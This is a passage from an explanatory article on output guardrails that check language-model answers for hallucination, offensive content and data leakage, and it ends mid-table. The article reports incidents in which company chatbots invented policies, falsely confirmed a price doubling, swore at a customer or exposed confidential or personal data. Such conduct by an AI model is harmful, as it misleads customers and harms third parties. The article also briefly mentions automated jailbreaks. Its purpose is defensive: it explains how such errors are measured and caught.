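# Hallucination, Offensive Content and Data Privacy: Why Language Model Outputs Need Separate Guardrail Checks

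## What an output guardrail is and the three risks it is asked to catch

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to continue a passage piece by piece. Companies build these models into customer-service chatbots, search tools and office software, where the answers often reach people without a member of staff reading them first. Some of those answers are false, some are abusive, and some reveal information the reader should not have. Many developers therefore add guardrails, which are checks outside the model that inspect its input or output and can pass, change or block it. An output guardrail inspects the model's answer before the user sees it. OpenAI's *How to use guardrails*, a guide for programmers, defines guardrails as "detective controls that aim to steer your application".

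### The path of one request

Suppose an energy supplier has a chat assistant on its website, and a customer asks it, "What does it cost to leave my contract early?" The request then passes through a series of components that are typical of applications built on large language models (LLMs), according to the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA).

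1. An input filter screens the question. It may remove or mask sensitive details, such as a card number, before the text goes any further.
2. A search component looks through the supplier's documents and fetches the clause on exit fees, which puts the fee at £40. It also fetches the customer's account record. Engineers call this design, in which the system fetches documents and the model answers from them, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).
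3. The application joins the question, the documents and a system prompt into one text and sends it to the model. The system prompt holds the developer's standing instructions, for example to be concise and to keep sensitive information private. The model writes a draft answer.
4. The output check examines the draft. It can let the draft through, alter it (by masking a phone number, say) or replace it with an apology.
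5. The customer reads whatever comes out.

At step 4 the developer decides whether to give the check only the draft, or also the question, the fetched clause and the customer's identity. A check that receives only the draft cannot compare it with the £40 clause. Some applications also take actions, such as issuing a refund. IMDA notes that in these applications the output filter may also examine the model's instructions to other software before they run.

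### How a guardrail differs from training

Model developers also try to prevent bad answers through training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. In Constitutional AI, the model criticises and revises its own drafts against written principles. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) groups such methods as internal safeguards. External safeguards, such as OpenAI's Moderation API and Meta's Llama Guard, use a separate classifier or language model to monitor inputs and outputs.

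Training changes what a model tends to write in every application that uses it, while a guardrail acts on a single text at the moment of use, without changing the model. This makes guardrails attractive to a business like the energy supplier, which probably rents its model from another company and cannot retrain it, but can decide what its website displays.

Training also leaves gaps. *DT-Guard* (2026) concludes that alignment training alone is not enough for open deployment, citing automated jailbreaks, which are programs that search for wordings that draw forbidden answers out of a trained model. Training examples are a sparse sample of an effectively unlimited range of conversations, according to *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026), and developers who push hard for safety often end up with a model that refuses harmless requests. *Understanding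 LLM Behavior* adds that most alignment work tests whether a model refuses an openly harmful request, and much less of it tests what happens when a user requests an innocent task, such as translation, but supplies harmful text.

Better instructions in the system prompt do not always fill these gaps. Testers who tried to provoke bad answers from GOV.UK Chat, a British government chatbot, found problems that the team building it did not believe it could solve by rewording the prompt. The team's decision record, *Output guardrails* (2024), gives this as the reason for adding a check on the answer.

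*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) criticizes industry systems such as NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails for being complex to integrate and making extra model calls, which slow the application and add engineering expense. Most developers who use guardrails treat them as an addition to training. *Overview of Guardrails*, from Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, acknowledges that leading models have built-in safety features but still recommends adding a moderation layer. It lists different tools for toxic language, personal information and hallucination.

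### Hallucination

Those three headings correspond to three of the five common risks on IMDA's list, which also includes bias in decisions and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. Hallucination is output that is false or unsupported by the source it should be based on. The energy supplier's assistant would be hallucinating if it replied, "You can leave free of charge in the first 60 days." The sentence is polite and plausible, but the contract contains no such exemption. Engineers use "groundedness" to mean how well the documents supplied to the model support the claims in its answer, and this answer has none.

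In a case that came to light in July 2026, the toilet-paper company Who Gives A Crap emailed a customer that a subscription would go from $66 for 48 rolls to $69.50 for 24. The 24 was a typing error for 48, and the actual rise was about 5%. When the customer queried it, the company's AI agent wrongly confirmed that the price would more than double. *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the company suspended the agent. The mistake misled the customer and also left the company without a service it relied on. The case also shows why the definition of hallucination has two halves. A check that compared the agent's answer with the email would have found no conflict, because the email itself was wrong.

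Other operators have lost customers or lawsuits. A support chatbot at Anysphere, which makes the coding assistant Cursor, invented a policy limiting the number of devices, and subscribers left, according to CX Network's *Chatbot hallucination at Anysphere sparks customer backlash and subscription cancellations*. Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger about a nonexistent refund policy. The airline argued that the correct rule was elsewhere on its website, but a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that defence in 2024, as PYMNTS's *In the GenAI Era, Why Are Customer Service Chatbots Dumb?* recounts. By mid-2026, courts, regulators and insurers were making businesses bear the cost of invented answers, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026).

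### Offensive content

Offensive content is output that is hateful, harassing, obscene or otherwise unacceptable under a stated content policy. For example, a model might answer, "The fee is £40. Only an idiot signs a contract without reading it." The fee is correct and the answer discloses no personal information, so the insult is the only fault.

In Britain in early 2024, the parcel firm DPD took down its website chatbot after an updated version swore at a customer and criticised the company, PYMNTS reports. DPD had installed the chatbot to help staff with a high volume of enquiries.

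Swearing would break almost any firm's rules. Criticism of the company is not hateful or obscene, and a consumer-advice site might welcome it, but few delivery firms would want it from their own chatbot. The definition therefore refers to a stated policy. IMDA's equivalent category, "undesirable content", likewise covers socially harmful material, illegal material and anything that violates the policies for the particular use. Policies also vary by country, and GovTech recommends LionGuard, a moderation model made for Singapore, because generic models may not suit local conditions. Developers set out such rules in formal lists of categories, called taxonomies.

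### Data leakage

Data leakage is the disclosure of personal or confidential information to someone who should not receive it. Much of the concern is about personally identifiable information (PII), such as a name, address or account number that identifies a person. The assistant might write: "The fee is £40. Maria Lopes, who had your flat before you, paid the same and still owes us £212." Every word may be true and the tone is friendly, but the reply harms Maria Lopes, who is not part of the conversation and may never learn of the disclosure.

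In early 2025, Sage Copilot, an assistant from the British accounting software maker Sage, "showed unrelated business information to a very small number of customers", according to a company spokesperson quoted by Futurism. The leak harmed the businesses that the information was about. Sage called the matter minor, denied that the assistant had exposed any invoices, and said it had put a fix in place.

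Whether a disclosure counts as a leak depends on who is reading and what rules apply, and that can be hard to settle. In January 2026 customers reported that Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, was summarising emails that their organisations had marked confidential. The labels and data-loss rules were set up correctly, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* (2026). CPO Magazine's *Bug in Copilot AI Tool Creates Summaries of Confidential Emails* traces the problem to a bug affecting the sent and draft folders. Microsoft issued a configuration update but described the error as a "non-issue". Employees who read summaries of their own sent mail learn nothing new, but their organisations had ruled that the tool must not process that mail at all.

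Companies also set different limits on what personal information their chatbots will reveal. The journalist Matt Novak asked five chatbots for his own phone number (Novak, 2026, *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*). ChatGPT gave an old one, apparently from a public-records request he had filed in 2016, along with a former address. Grok, Claude, Perplexity and Gemini declined to give his number.

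One answer can be both a hallucination and a privacy harm. Between August and October 2026, a Spanish engineer identified only as Fernando received at least eight calls and messages meant for pharmacies, shops and other businesses. In most of the cases with a known origin, Google's Gemini Flash had given his personal number as the business's contact; ChatGPT had done so in one. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number*, drawing on the newspaper *El País*, gives two explanations. The safety researcher Linda Petrini thinks the number may have appeared on commercial web pages included in the systems' data. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo suggests that the model may have generated it without a source, since the digits models produce are not perfectly random and some sequences recur. Google also suggested hallucination as the cause.

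Petrini notes that European data-protection law lets Fernando ask both companies to remove the number, but if Hernández-Orallo is right, there may be no stored record to remove. Daniel Abraham, a software engineer whose number Gemini gave out as customer support for the company PayBox, filed a deletion request but says strangers still write to him every day, according to apd.cat's *Requests to delete AI data grow 400%*.

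An output check can act only on what a model discloses, not on how a company gathered its data. Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* summarises a case about data gathering, in which a Seoul court ruled in June 2025 against the chatbot maker Scatter Lab for using some 9.4 billion lines of private chat without meaningful consent. The court ordered the company to pay up to 400,000 won per plaintiff, and the judgment is now under appeal.

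### How to measure a check

Every check misses some bad answers and stops some good ones. Suppose the energy supplier has staff read 1,000 of its assistant's answers, and they judge 50 bad and 950 acceptable. The supplier then runs an output check on the same answers and compares the check's flags with the staff's verdicts.

| | Truly bad | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the check | 40 | 38 | 78 |
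| Passed by the check | 10 | 912 | 922 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of bad outputs that the check flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are bad, here 40 of 78, or 51%. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable outputs that the check flags, here 38 of 950, or 4%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is 0.625 here. Accuracy is much less useful, because this check judges 952 of 1,000 answers correctly and a check that never flagged anything would judge 950 correctly.

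Most checks produce a score, for example between 0 and 1, and flag an answer when the score reaches a threshold that the developer sets. Suppose the supplier raises the threshold, and the check now flags only 25 of the bad answers and 5 of the acceptable ones. Recall drops to 50%, precision rises to 83% and the false positive rate falls to about 0.5%. F1 is still exactly 0.625, although 15 more bad answers reach customers and 33 fewer acceptable ones are blocked. Which threshold is better depends on how much damage a bad answer does. IMDA declines to set a universal standard for this reason, and notes that a medical diagnosis tool needs a different level of accuracy from a general enquiry service.

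Precision also depends on how common bad answers are. A guardrail with 80% recall and a 4% false positive rate would have 95% precision on a test set in which half the answers were bad. If only 5 in every 1,000 answers were bad, its precision would be about 9%, and staff reviewing the flags would find roughly ten false alarms for each real problem. High precision on a balanced test set may therefore be a poor guide to precision in a live service.

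The table's first column depends on human judgement, and IMDA warns that even human annotators may disagree on subjective topics. The column also depends on what the staff were looking for. The answer with the "idiot" remark belongs there if they were looking for insults, and in the next column if they were looking for false statements about fees. A developer has to define "bad" before calculating any of these figures, and then decide how many checks to build. The GOV.UK Chat team considered both a separate model call for each guardrail and a single call for all of them. Can one check catch hallucination, offensive content and data leakage? If not, how should a developer decide which checks to install?

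## Checking for hallucination

A check for hallucination has to compare the model's answer with something. If the application gave the model documents, the check can use those. Otherwise it can use other answers from the same model, or evidence that it looks up. Each comparison misses errors that another would catch.

### Unsupported answers and false answers

Hallucination covers both unsupported and false answers. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how researchers test hallucination detectors, treats unsupported answers as failures of faithfulness and false answers as failures of factuality. An answer is faithful if it is supported by the source that the system supplied or retrieved, and factual if it is consistent with what is known about the world at a given time.

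Suppose an online shop's chatbot answers questions from the shop's returns page. The page reads: "Customers may return unused goods within 14 days of delivery. We pay refunds within 5 to 7 working days of receiving the goods. Customers pay for return postage." A customer asks about returning some headphones, and the chatbot mentions that the manufacturer gives a two-year guarantee. This is true, but nothing on the returns page supports it.

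Now suppose that the shop extended the return period to 30 days last week and nobody updated the page. If the chatbot tells the customer that the limit is 14 days, its answer is false even though the page fully supports it. The AI agent at Who Gives A Crap made the same kind of mistake when it confirmed a typing error in the company's own email.

A groundedness check tests faithfulness, so it would flag the guarantee and pass the outdated limit. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan et al., 2026) divides unfaithful statements into "intrinsic" ones, which contradict the source, and "extrinsic" ones, which can't be verified from it. A promise of 60 days to return the headphones would be intrinsic, while the guarantee is extrinsic. The distinction matters because an extrinsic statement may be harmless, but an intrinsic one is wrong whenever the source is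 right.

Faithfulness also depends on the search component fetching the right text. If it fetches the shop's terms for business customers, the chatbot may give a private customer an answer that accurately reflects the wrong page. IMDA compares this to a student in an open-book exam who answers from the wrong chapter. It recommends testing retrieval separately by comparing the passages the system fetched with those it should have fetched.

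### A groundedness check, step by step

Suppose the chatbot replies, "You can return the headphones within 14 days of delivery. We will refund you within 5 to 7 working days of receiving them, and return postage is free." The promise of free postage contradicts the page. A typical groundedness check would examine the reply in five steps.

1. Split the answer into claims. A language model can do this if the developer instructs it to list the separate facts. This reply contains three.
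2. Pair each claim with the source text, which here is the returns page.
3. Score whether the text entails the claim. A text entails a claim if anyone who accepts the text must also accept the claim. A trained model reads each pair and produces a score, here between 0 and 1.
4. Combine the claim scores into a score for the whole answer.
5. Compare that score with a threshold, and flag the answer if it falls below.

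| Claim | Relevant source text | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The customer can return the headphones within 14 days of delivery. | "within 14 days of delivery" | 0.97 |
| The shop will pay the refund within 5 to 7 working days of receiving the headphones. | "within 5 to 7 working days of receiving the goods" | 0.94 |
| Return postage is free. | "Customers pay for return postage" | 0.03 |

These invented scores average 0.65, and the lowest is 0.03. If the check counts a claim as supported when it scores at least 0.5, the page supports two of the three claims, or 67%. With a threshold of 0.6, the reply would fail if judged by its lowest score, but it would pass if judged by its average or its share of supported claims, and the customer would read the false promise.

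A false claim lowers the average score less as answers get longer, since one false claim among twenty still leaves 95% supported. Using the lowest score instead makes longer answers more likely to be flagged by mistake. If the scoring model wrongly rejects 4% of good claims, and its mistakes are independent, the check will flag about 12% of flawless three-claim answers and 56% of flawless twenty-claim answers. IMDA suggests a yes or no for short answers and a percentage for long ones. When Chen and colleagues label answers for testing, they count the whole answer as unfaithful if even one sentence is unsupported.

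The splitting step also affects the result. If the model had divided the first claim in two ("the customer can return the headphones" and "the limit is 14 days from delivery"), the share of supported claims would have been 75%, even though the reply contained the same error. Belikova and Rykov therefore treat splitting as part of the detector. A poor score may reflect bad splitting, bad scoring or both.

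At the pairing step, the check needs every passage the model had. If the model used a delivery page that was missing from the check, a correct claim about delivery will look invented. *MuninAI* (2026) describes an AI system that research groups run on their own machines. The system assembles the passages for the check from a list of its search tools, and an early version of that list omitted two tools.

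Developers mainly score outputs with either a small model trained for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text entails another, or a large language model prompted to judge. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) notes that LLM judges agree well with people but add a cost to every query, and that early inference models transferred poorly to checking summaries. The *MuninAI* system uses MiniCheck, a small model trained for this kind of check, partly because sending private text to an outside judge would defeat the purpose of running the system locally.

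MiniCheck's developers first tested it on 120 answers from RAGTruth, a collection of machine-written texts in which people have marked unsupported passages. They measured AUROC, the probability that a check gives a randomly chosen bad answer a worse score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect check gives 1. MiniCheck reached 0.95 on question answering, but only 0.71 and 0.72 on RAGTruth's other two tasks, summarising and writing text from structured data. Testing it only on question answering would not have revealed this drop.

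Checking an answer claim by claim can detect hallucination more accurately than judging the whole answer at once. *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection* (Vukovic, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on RAGTruth, all using Gemini 2.5 Flash. Average F1 over the three tasks was 61.6% with a single verdict per answer and 65.7% with claim-by-claim checking. The paper's own method, in which the model turns the source into a small database and queries it, reached 71.3%.

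Both gains came from fewer false alarms. Average precision rose from 48% with the single verdict to 53% with claims and 62% with the database, while recall fell from 95% to 92% and then 89%. The database method needs five model calls and more than five times as much input text as the single verdict. It also helped three other, open models much less, changing F1 by between −0.1 and +2.3 percentage points.

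### Checking without a source: disagreement between samples

Many chatbots answer general questions without source documents. In these cases, a check can ask the model the same question several times and measure how much the answers disagree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed a widely used version of this check in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. It looks for "confabulations", claims that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with the random numbers used to generate the text. When they asked a model for the target of the drug sotorasib, it sometimes named the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D.

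The method first samples several answers. It then groups them by meaning, putting two answers in the same cluster if each entails the other, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about the capital of France. Finally it computes the semantic entropy of the clusters:

SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) log P(c | x)

Here x is the question, the sum runs over the clusters c, and P(c | x) is the probability that the model's answer falls in cluster c. If the model's probabilities are available, the check estimates P(c | x) by adding up the probabilities of the answers in each cluster and rescaling the totals to sum to 1. Otherwise, it uses the share of samples in each cluster, which Farquhar and colleagues found works about as well.

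*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) gives an example from a multiple-choice test whose correct answer was B. Five samples from a small model gave D, A, B, D and C. Grouping identical answers produces four clusters with probabilities 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, so the entropy is 1.922 bits. Five identical answers would have given 0. The model's token probabilities did not help detect the error, because it had produced its original answer, D, with almost complete certainty.

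Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and school mathematics. They withheld the background passages to provoke errors and sampled ten answers per question. Over 30 combinations of task and model, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning and 0.698 for a method in which the model rates its own answer. For longer texts, they split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 factual claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and measured disagreement among the answers to those questions.

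The clustering can go wrong. In one example, some samples gave the launch date of a television service as 1 October 1998 and others gave only 1998. The method put them in separate clusters, so it flagged a correct answer.

### Why consistent errors escape, and what looking up adds

Sampling cannot expose an error that the model makes every time. All the samples fall into one cluster, the entropy is zero, and the answer looks as reliable as a well-known fact. A model might make such an error about the headphones if it had learned from thousands of other shops that returns take 30 days. Farquhar and colleagues exclude consistent errors from their method's scope, such as misconceptions learned from training data.

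Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested how well semantic entropy detects errors that a model repeats consistently. They asked four models science and trivia questions and drew 15 more samples for each wrong answer. If all 15 had the same meaning as the original error, they classed the error as self-consistent. Semantic entropy distinguished the other errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. For self-consistent errors, its AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54, which is about as good as guessing or worse. It can do worse than guessing because correct answers sometimes vary a little between samples, while self-consistent errors by definition do not.

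*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found a similar weakness on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong. Semantic entropy reached only 0.58 there.

Tan and colleagues compared nine Qwen and Llama models of different sizes. The larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. If this pattern continues, sampling will catch a smaller share of errors as models grow.

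A second model can help, because different models tend to make different consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. Tan and colleagues therefore trained a small classifier on a second model's internal activity as that model read the first model's answer. Combining this classifier with a similar one on the first model improved detection of self-consistent errors in every test they ran. The method needs labelled training examples and access to the internals of both models. Companies that rent a model through an interface usually lack that access.

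Another option is to reword the question. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates errors that persist under every rewording from errors that disappear under at least one. It uses "confabulation" only for the persistent kind, which is almost the reverse of Farquhar and colleagues' usage. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) gives some reason to expect further probing to help. In the nine models it studied, between 16% and 47% of hallucinated answers occurred when the model had given the correct answer a probability of at least 0.2.

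A check can also split the answer into claims as before, search a reference work or the web for evidence on each one, and score whether the evidence entails it. This can catch an error the model makes consistently, since the evidence comes from outside the model. However, it requires a search for every claim, and an outdated answer will pass if the evidence comes from an equally outdated web page. The shop would gain little from this method, because the only authority on its postage charges is its own returns page.

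### What to do with a flagged answer

Hallucinations are rarely as easy to repair as privacy leaks. A privacy check can mask a phone number and leave the rest of the reply usable, but a low score on a hallucination check shows that support is missing without supplying the correct fact. If the shop deleted "return postage is free", a customer who had asked about postage would get no answer. Developers therefore usually generate a new answer, show the user the evidence, or decline to answer.

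A new attempt works best when something changes, such as the documents, the instructions or the model. In the multiple-choice example, the entropy exceeded the threshold of 1.343 bits, so the system passed the question to a model six times larger, which correctly chose B. Repeating the same attempt is riskier. Suppose a check catches 80% of bad drafts, its misses are independent, and the model cannot answer a particular question correctly. The chance that a bad draft gets through is 20% with one attempt and 49% with up to three.

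A check can also show the evidence and leave the decision to the reader. According to IMDA, GPT-Legal, a Singaporean tool that summarises court judgments, highlights paragraphs that have weak support in the source. It also marks names that appear in the summary but not in the judgment, and links passages to the original text. This suits lawyers, who can read the judgment themselves, but a shop customer is less likely to check the source.

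Declining to answer is the most cautious response. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends it for medicine when the approved sources contain no evidence, and describes semantic entropy as a possible safety gate. The drawback is that some of the withheld answers would have been correct. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) points out that a model trained to decline when uncertain may also withhold correct answers, while tests that mark answers only right or wrong reward guessing.

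### How detectors performed in 2026 tests

Chen and colleagues, at Amazon and Carnegie Mellon University, suspected that popular tests made detectors look too good. HaluEval, a widely used benchmark, contains false answers that a model was instructed to write, rather than natural mistakes. The team built its own benchmark, TRIVIA+, from the natural errors three language models made when answering questions from supplied documents. To find enough errors, they kept questions on which the largest model's answer shared few words with the reference answer. Trained annotators then labelled each sentence, with up to six people judging the same sample. TRIVIA+ has 3,224 samples, with documents of up to 94,000 characters.

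They tried six detectors. Two measured disagreement between samples, three used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge with different prompts, and one was a smaller model that they fine-tuned, or trained further, on labelled examples.

| Benchmark | Origin of the errors | Share of bad answers | F1 of the plain judge | F1 range, all detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Written on instruction | 50% | 0.83 | 0.83–1.00 |
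| RAGTruth (questions) | Natural | 29% | 0.62 | 0.34–0.67 |
| Dolly | Natural | 45% | 0.65 | 0.65–0.67 |
| TRIVIA+ | Natural | 35% | 0.69 | 0.61–0.69 |

Every detector scored at least 0.8 on HaluEval, but none reached 0.7 on natural errors. The fine-tuned model scored 0.996 on HaluEval and 0.66 on TRIVIA+, which suggests that errors written on instruction have a style that a detector can learn. On TRIVIA+, the plain judge had a recall of 82% and a precision of 60%.

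The judge and the fine-tuned model both performed worse on long documents. The judge's F1 was 0.71 when the source had fewer than 1,000 characters and 0.62 when it had more than 5,000. The fine-tuned model's F1 fell from 0.73 to 0.50. This matters for RAG applications, which may pass many pages to the model at once.

The ceiling of 0.7 applies to the detectors that Chen and colleagues tried. Vukovic and colleagues list a published result of 0.75 on RAGTruth's questions for RAG-HAT, a detector fine-tuned on that benchmark's training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and current models may be better judges. The labels are also imperfect. In training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, although combining several votes improves on that.

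An answer may also need to match sources other than documents, such as the program files and tool output that coding assistants use. Kovács, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Document Grounding*, built a benchmark for such cases, with 74,285 new examples drawn from code, tool output, research papers, software documentation and Wikipedia. They started with correct answers and had a model insert small errors, such as a function name that does not exist. Because they knew which characters had changed, they could test whether a detector finds the faulty passage, or "span", as well as whether it flags the answer.

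Kovács and colleagues tested four existing detectors that judge whole answers on the 2,015 coding examples, including Granite Guardian, a model that also screens for other risks. Precision was between 0.50 and 0.53. Since 50.3% of the answers were bad, flagging answers at random would have given about the same precision. MiniCheck had a recall of 1.00 and an F1 of 0.67, which is what a detector would score by flagging every answer. The detectors often treated correct new code as unsupported. A bug fix contains lines that are not in the original program, so a detector has to check whether the change follows from the request.

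Their own fine-tuned model, with two billion parameters, did much better, with an F1 of 0.84 for whole coding answers and 0.60 for locating the faulty spans. The best general-purpose judge they tested scored 0.22 on locating the spans. The fine-tuned model had an advantage because its training errors were made by the same process as the test errors, and the HaluEval results are a reason to expect lower scores on natural mistakes.

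*SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) tests how well detectors transfer between tasks. It combines 6,461 examples from six existing datasets, in which people had marked the unsupported spans, and covers six tasks, including summarising, translation and biography. A model fine-tuned on RAGTruth had the best overall F1 for locating spans, 0.52, but it scored 0.87 on RAGTruth's own questions and only 0.33 and 0.44 on two other sets of questions. GPT-5-mini, with a prompt and no special training, scored 0.50 overall, and its scores varied much less across tasks.

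Fine-tuned detectors also tended to flag hallucinations at the rate found in their training data. One detector, trained on a set in which 96% of examples contained a hallucination, flagged far too much when errors were rare.

Some of the apparent failures may be labelling mistakes. GPT-5-mini's flags overlapped with 75% of the spans that people had marked. Huang and Lane used GPT-5.4 to classify the spans GPT-5-mini missed, and it attributed 64% of them to labelling mistakes. People did not verify this classification, so the figure is only a rough indication.

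### Why scores from different benchmarks cannot be compared

A detector with a published F1 of 0.84 on one benchmark may be no better than a detector with 0.69 on another. Belikova and Rykov argue that a score depends on both the detector and the benchmark, and they identify three ways in which benchmarks differ.

The first is provenance, or where the errors came from. The gap between HaluEval and the natural benchmarks shows how much this can matter.

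Benchmarks also differ in the kinds of error they label. A faithfulness benchmark counts the true remark about the headphones' guarantee as an error, but a factuality benchmark does not, so a detector that flagged the remark would be scored as correct only on the faithfulness benchmark.

The remaining difference is granularity, the unit that the benchmark scores. On the same RAGTruth texts, the model that Kovács and colleagues trained has an F1 of 0.82 for whole answers and 0.57 for spans. "Span-level" scoring itself covers several measures. In an example from Belikova and Rykov, the same prediction scores anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the benchmark marks errors by character, word, named entity or sentence.

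People also disagree about where an error begins and ends. In the reply about the headphones, one annotator might mark only "free" and another "return postage is free". Belikova and Rykov studied 376 cases in which one annotator's marking lay inside the area the others had marked. These markings scored an average of 0.03 on a measure that requires identical boundaries and 1.00 on a measure that accepts any marking inside the larger area. However, the second measure would also give a full score to a detector that highlighted a single letter of each error.

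F1 also depends on the share of bad answers. A detector that flags everything scores 0.67 when half the answers are bad and 0.52 when 35% are. To compare two detectors, the shop's staff would have to label a sample of its chatbot's real answers using one definition of an unsupported claim, then run both detectors on that sample.

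## Checking for offensive content

A hallucination check compares an answer with facts, whereas catching an insult, such as the energy supplier's remark about idiots, requires a policy against insults and a way to decide whether a reply breaks it. Most applications make that decision with a content classifier, a program that scores text against categories such as hate, harassment and sexual content.

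### From text to a decision

The classifier splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and a neural network converts them into category scores. The application compares each score with a threshold. OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, one of nine moderation systems audited in *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026), returns separate scores for "hate", which concerns groups such as races and religions, and "harassment", which covers abuse of any target. If the energy supplier's reply scores 0.71 for harassment and 0.03 for hate, and both thresholds are 0.5, the application will block it as harassment.

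Guard models are language models or classifiers trained to label prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. Many derive their scores from the probabilities of the next token. Google's ShieldGemma takes a text and a policy, and computes how likely it is to answer "Yes" (the text breaks the policy) rather than "No":

P(violation) = e^y / (e^y + e^n)

Here y and n are the network's raw scores for the two words. If y is 2 and n is 1, the probability is 0.73.

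*YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes a slightly different method. Alibaba's guard model produces one token that names a risk category, and the probability of that token serves as its confidence. The application flags the text only if the confidence reaches the threshold for that category. If the model gives harassment a probability of 0.40, hate 0.35 and "safe" 0.25, a threshold of 0.5 lets the text through, even though the total probability that it is unsafe is 0.75.

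### Word lists and toxicity classifiers

The earliest filters searched text for a list of forbidden words. The policy was easy to change by editing the list, but word matching cannot distinguish an insult from a complaint about one. Simple machine-learning classifiers followed, and *Challenger at MultiPRIDE* (2026) notes that both approaches struggled with context, ambiguity and sarcasm.

The best-known toxicity classifier is Perspective API, which many online platforms used to screen comments and which is now being retired. It scores text for qualities such as "identity attack". OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that this type of classifier is never given the written policy. People label thousands of examples according to the policy, and the classifier infers the rule from what the unsafe examples have in common. A new policy therefore requires new labels and retraining,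 but the classifier is fast and cheap to run.

### Guard models with a fixed category list

Meta's Llama Guard 3 can check a prompt or a response. It labels the text safe or unsafe and, if unsafe, gives the code of a hazard category. Its 14 categories come from a taxonomy by MLCommons, a consortium of companies, universities and civil-society groups. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, outputs three yes-or-no labels: whether the request is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. It does not name a hazard category, so an operator cannot see which rule a text broke.

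An operator can ignore a category without retraining the model, or move the category's threshold if the model supplies scores. Redefining a category usually requires retraining. YuFeng-XGuard is a partial exception, because it accepts extra rules with each request in addition to its 28 built-in categories. It reached an F1 of 0.91 on a test with new rules for an online marketplace. On a test that widened or narrowed existing categories, its F1 was 0.75 and its precision only 0.65. The tests used different texts, but the gap suggests that overriding a rule learned in training is harder than adding a new one.

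These models also differ greatly in speed. In *GLiNER Guard*, Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) timed several on the same hardware. WildGuard took 0.74 seconds per request, and YuFeng-XGuard, which can decide after one token, took 0.05 seconds. The paper's own much smaller classifiers took 0.02 seconds.

### Guard models that read a written policy

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes two inputs, a policy and the text to classify, and returns a decision with its reasoning. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends that a policy contain instructions, definitions, criteria and examples of both violating and acceptable text, in about 400 to 600 tokens. The model can also cite the rule a text broke and give a short reason, for example that the text compares a protected group to animals. The operator can change the policy by editing its text.

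This flexibility takes computing power every time the model runs. OpenAI uses a similar model internally, and in some recent launches safety reasoning took up to 16% of total computing power. To reduce this, the company uses small, fast classifiers to select which content the model checks. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard.

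A model that reads a policy does not always apply it correctly. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger gpt-oss-safeguard scored 46.3% and GPT-5 scored 43.2% on an internal OpenAI test that counted an answer as correct only if it was right under every policy supplied. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could list every rule broken in each of 1,000 machine-written conversations. With about 16 independent rules per policy, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard gave exactly the right list in 38.6% of cases. When the policies also had exceptions and conditions, its score fell to 2.0%, while that of GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, fell from 54.0% to 35.3%.

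When the researchers instead gave gpt-oss-safeguard one rule at a time, with the relevant context already sorted, it scored 42.3% on the policies with exceptions. This method takes a separate model call for every rule. Requiring an exact list of broken rules is also stricter than most applications need, since one broken rule is enough to block an answer.

*GuardBench* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2024) compared guard models on 40 datasets and found that a general-purpose instruction-following model of similar size was competitive with them. Developers are also extending guard models to agents. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a small model that checks records of an agent's behaviour against a user's own rules. It was right 89% of the time on one benchmark and 72% on another.

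### One slur in three answers

Suppose a public library has a chatbot that searches its archive and helps visitors edit their own writing. It drafts three answers containing the same slur for gay men. The scores below are invented.

| Draft answer | Score from the text alone | What the conversation adds |
|---|---|---|
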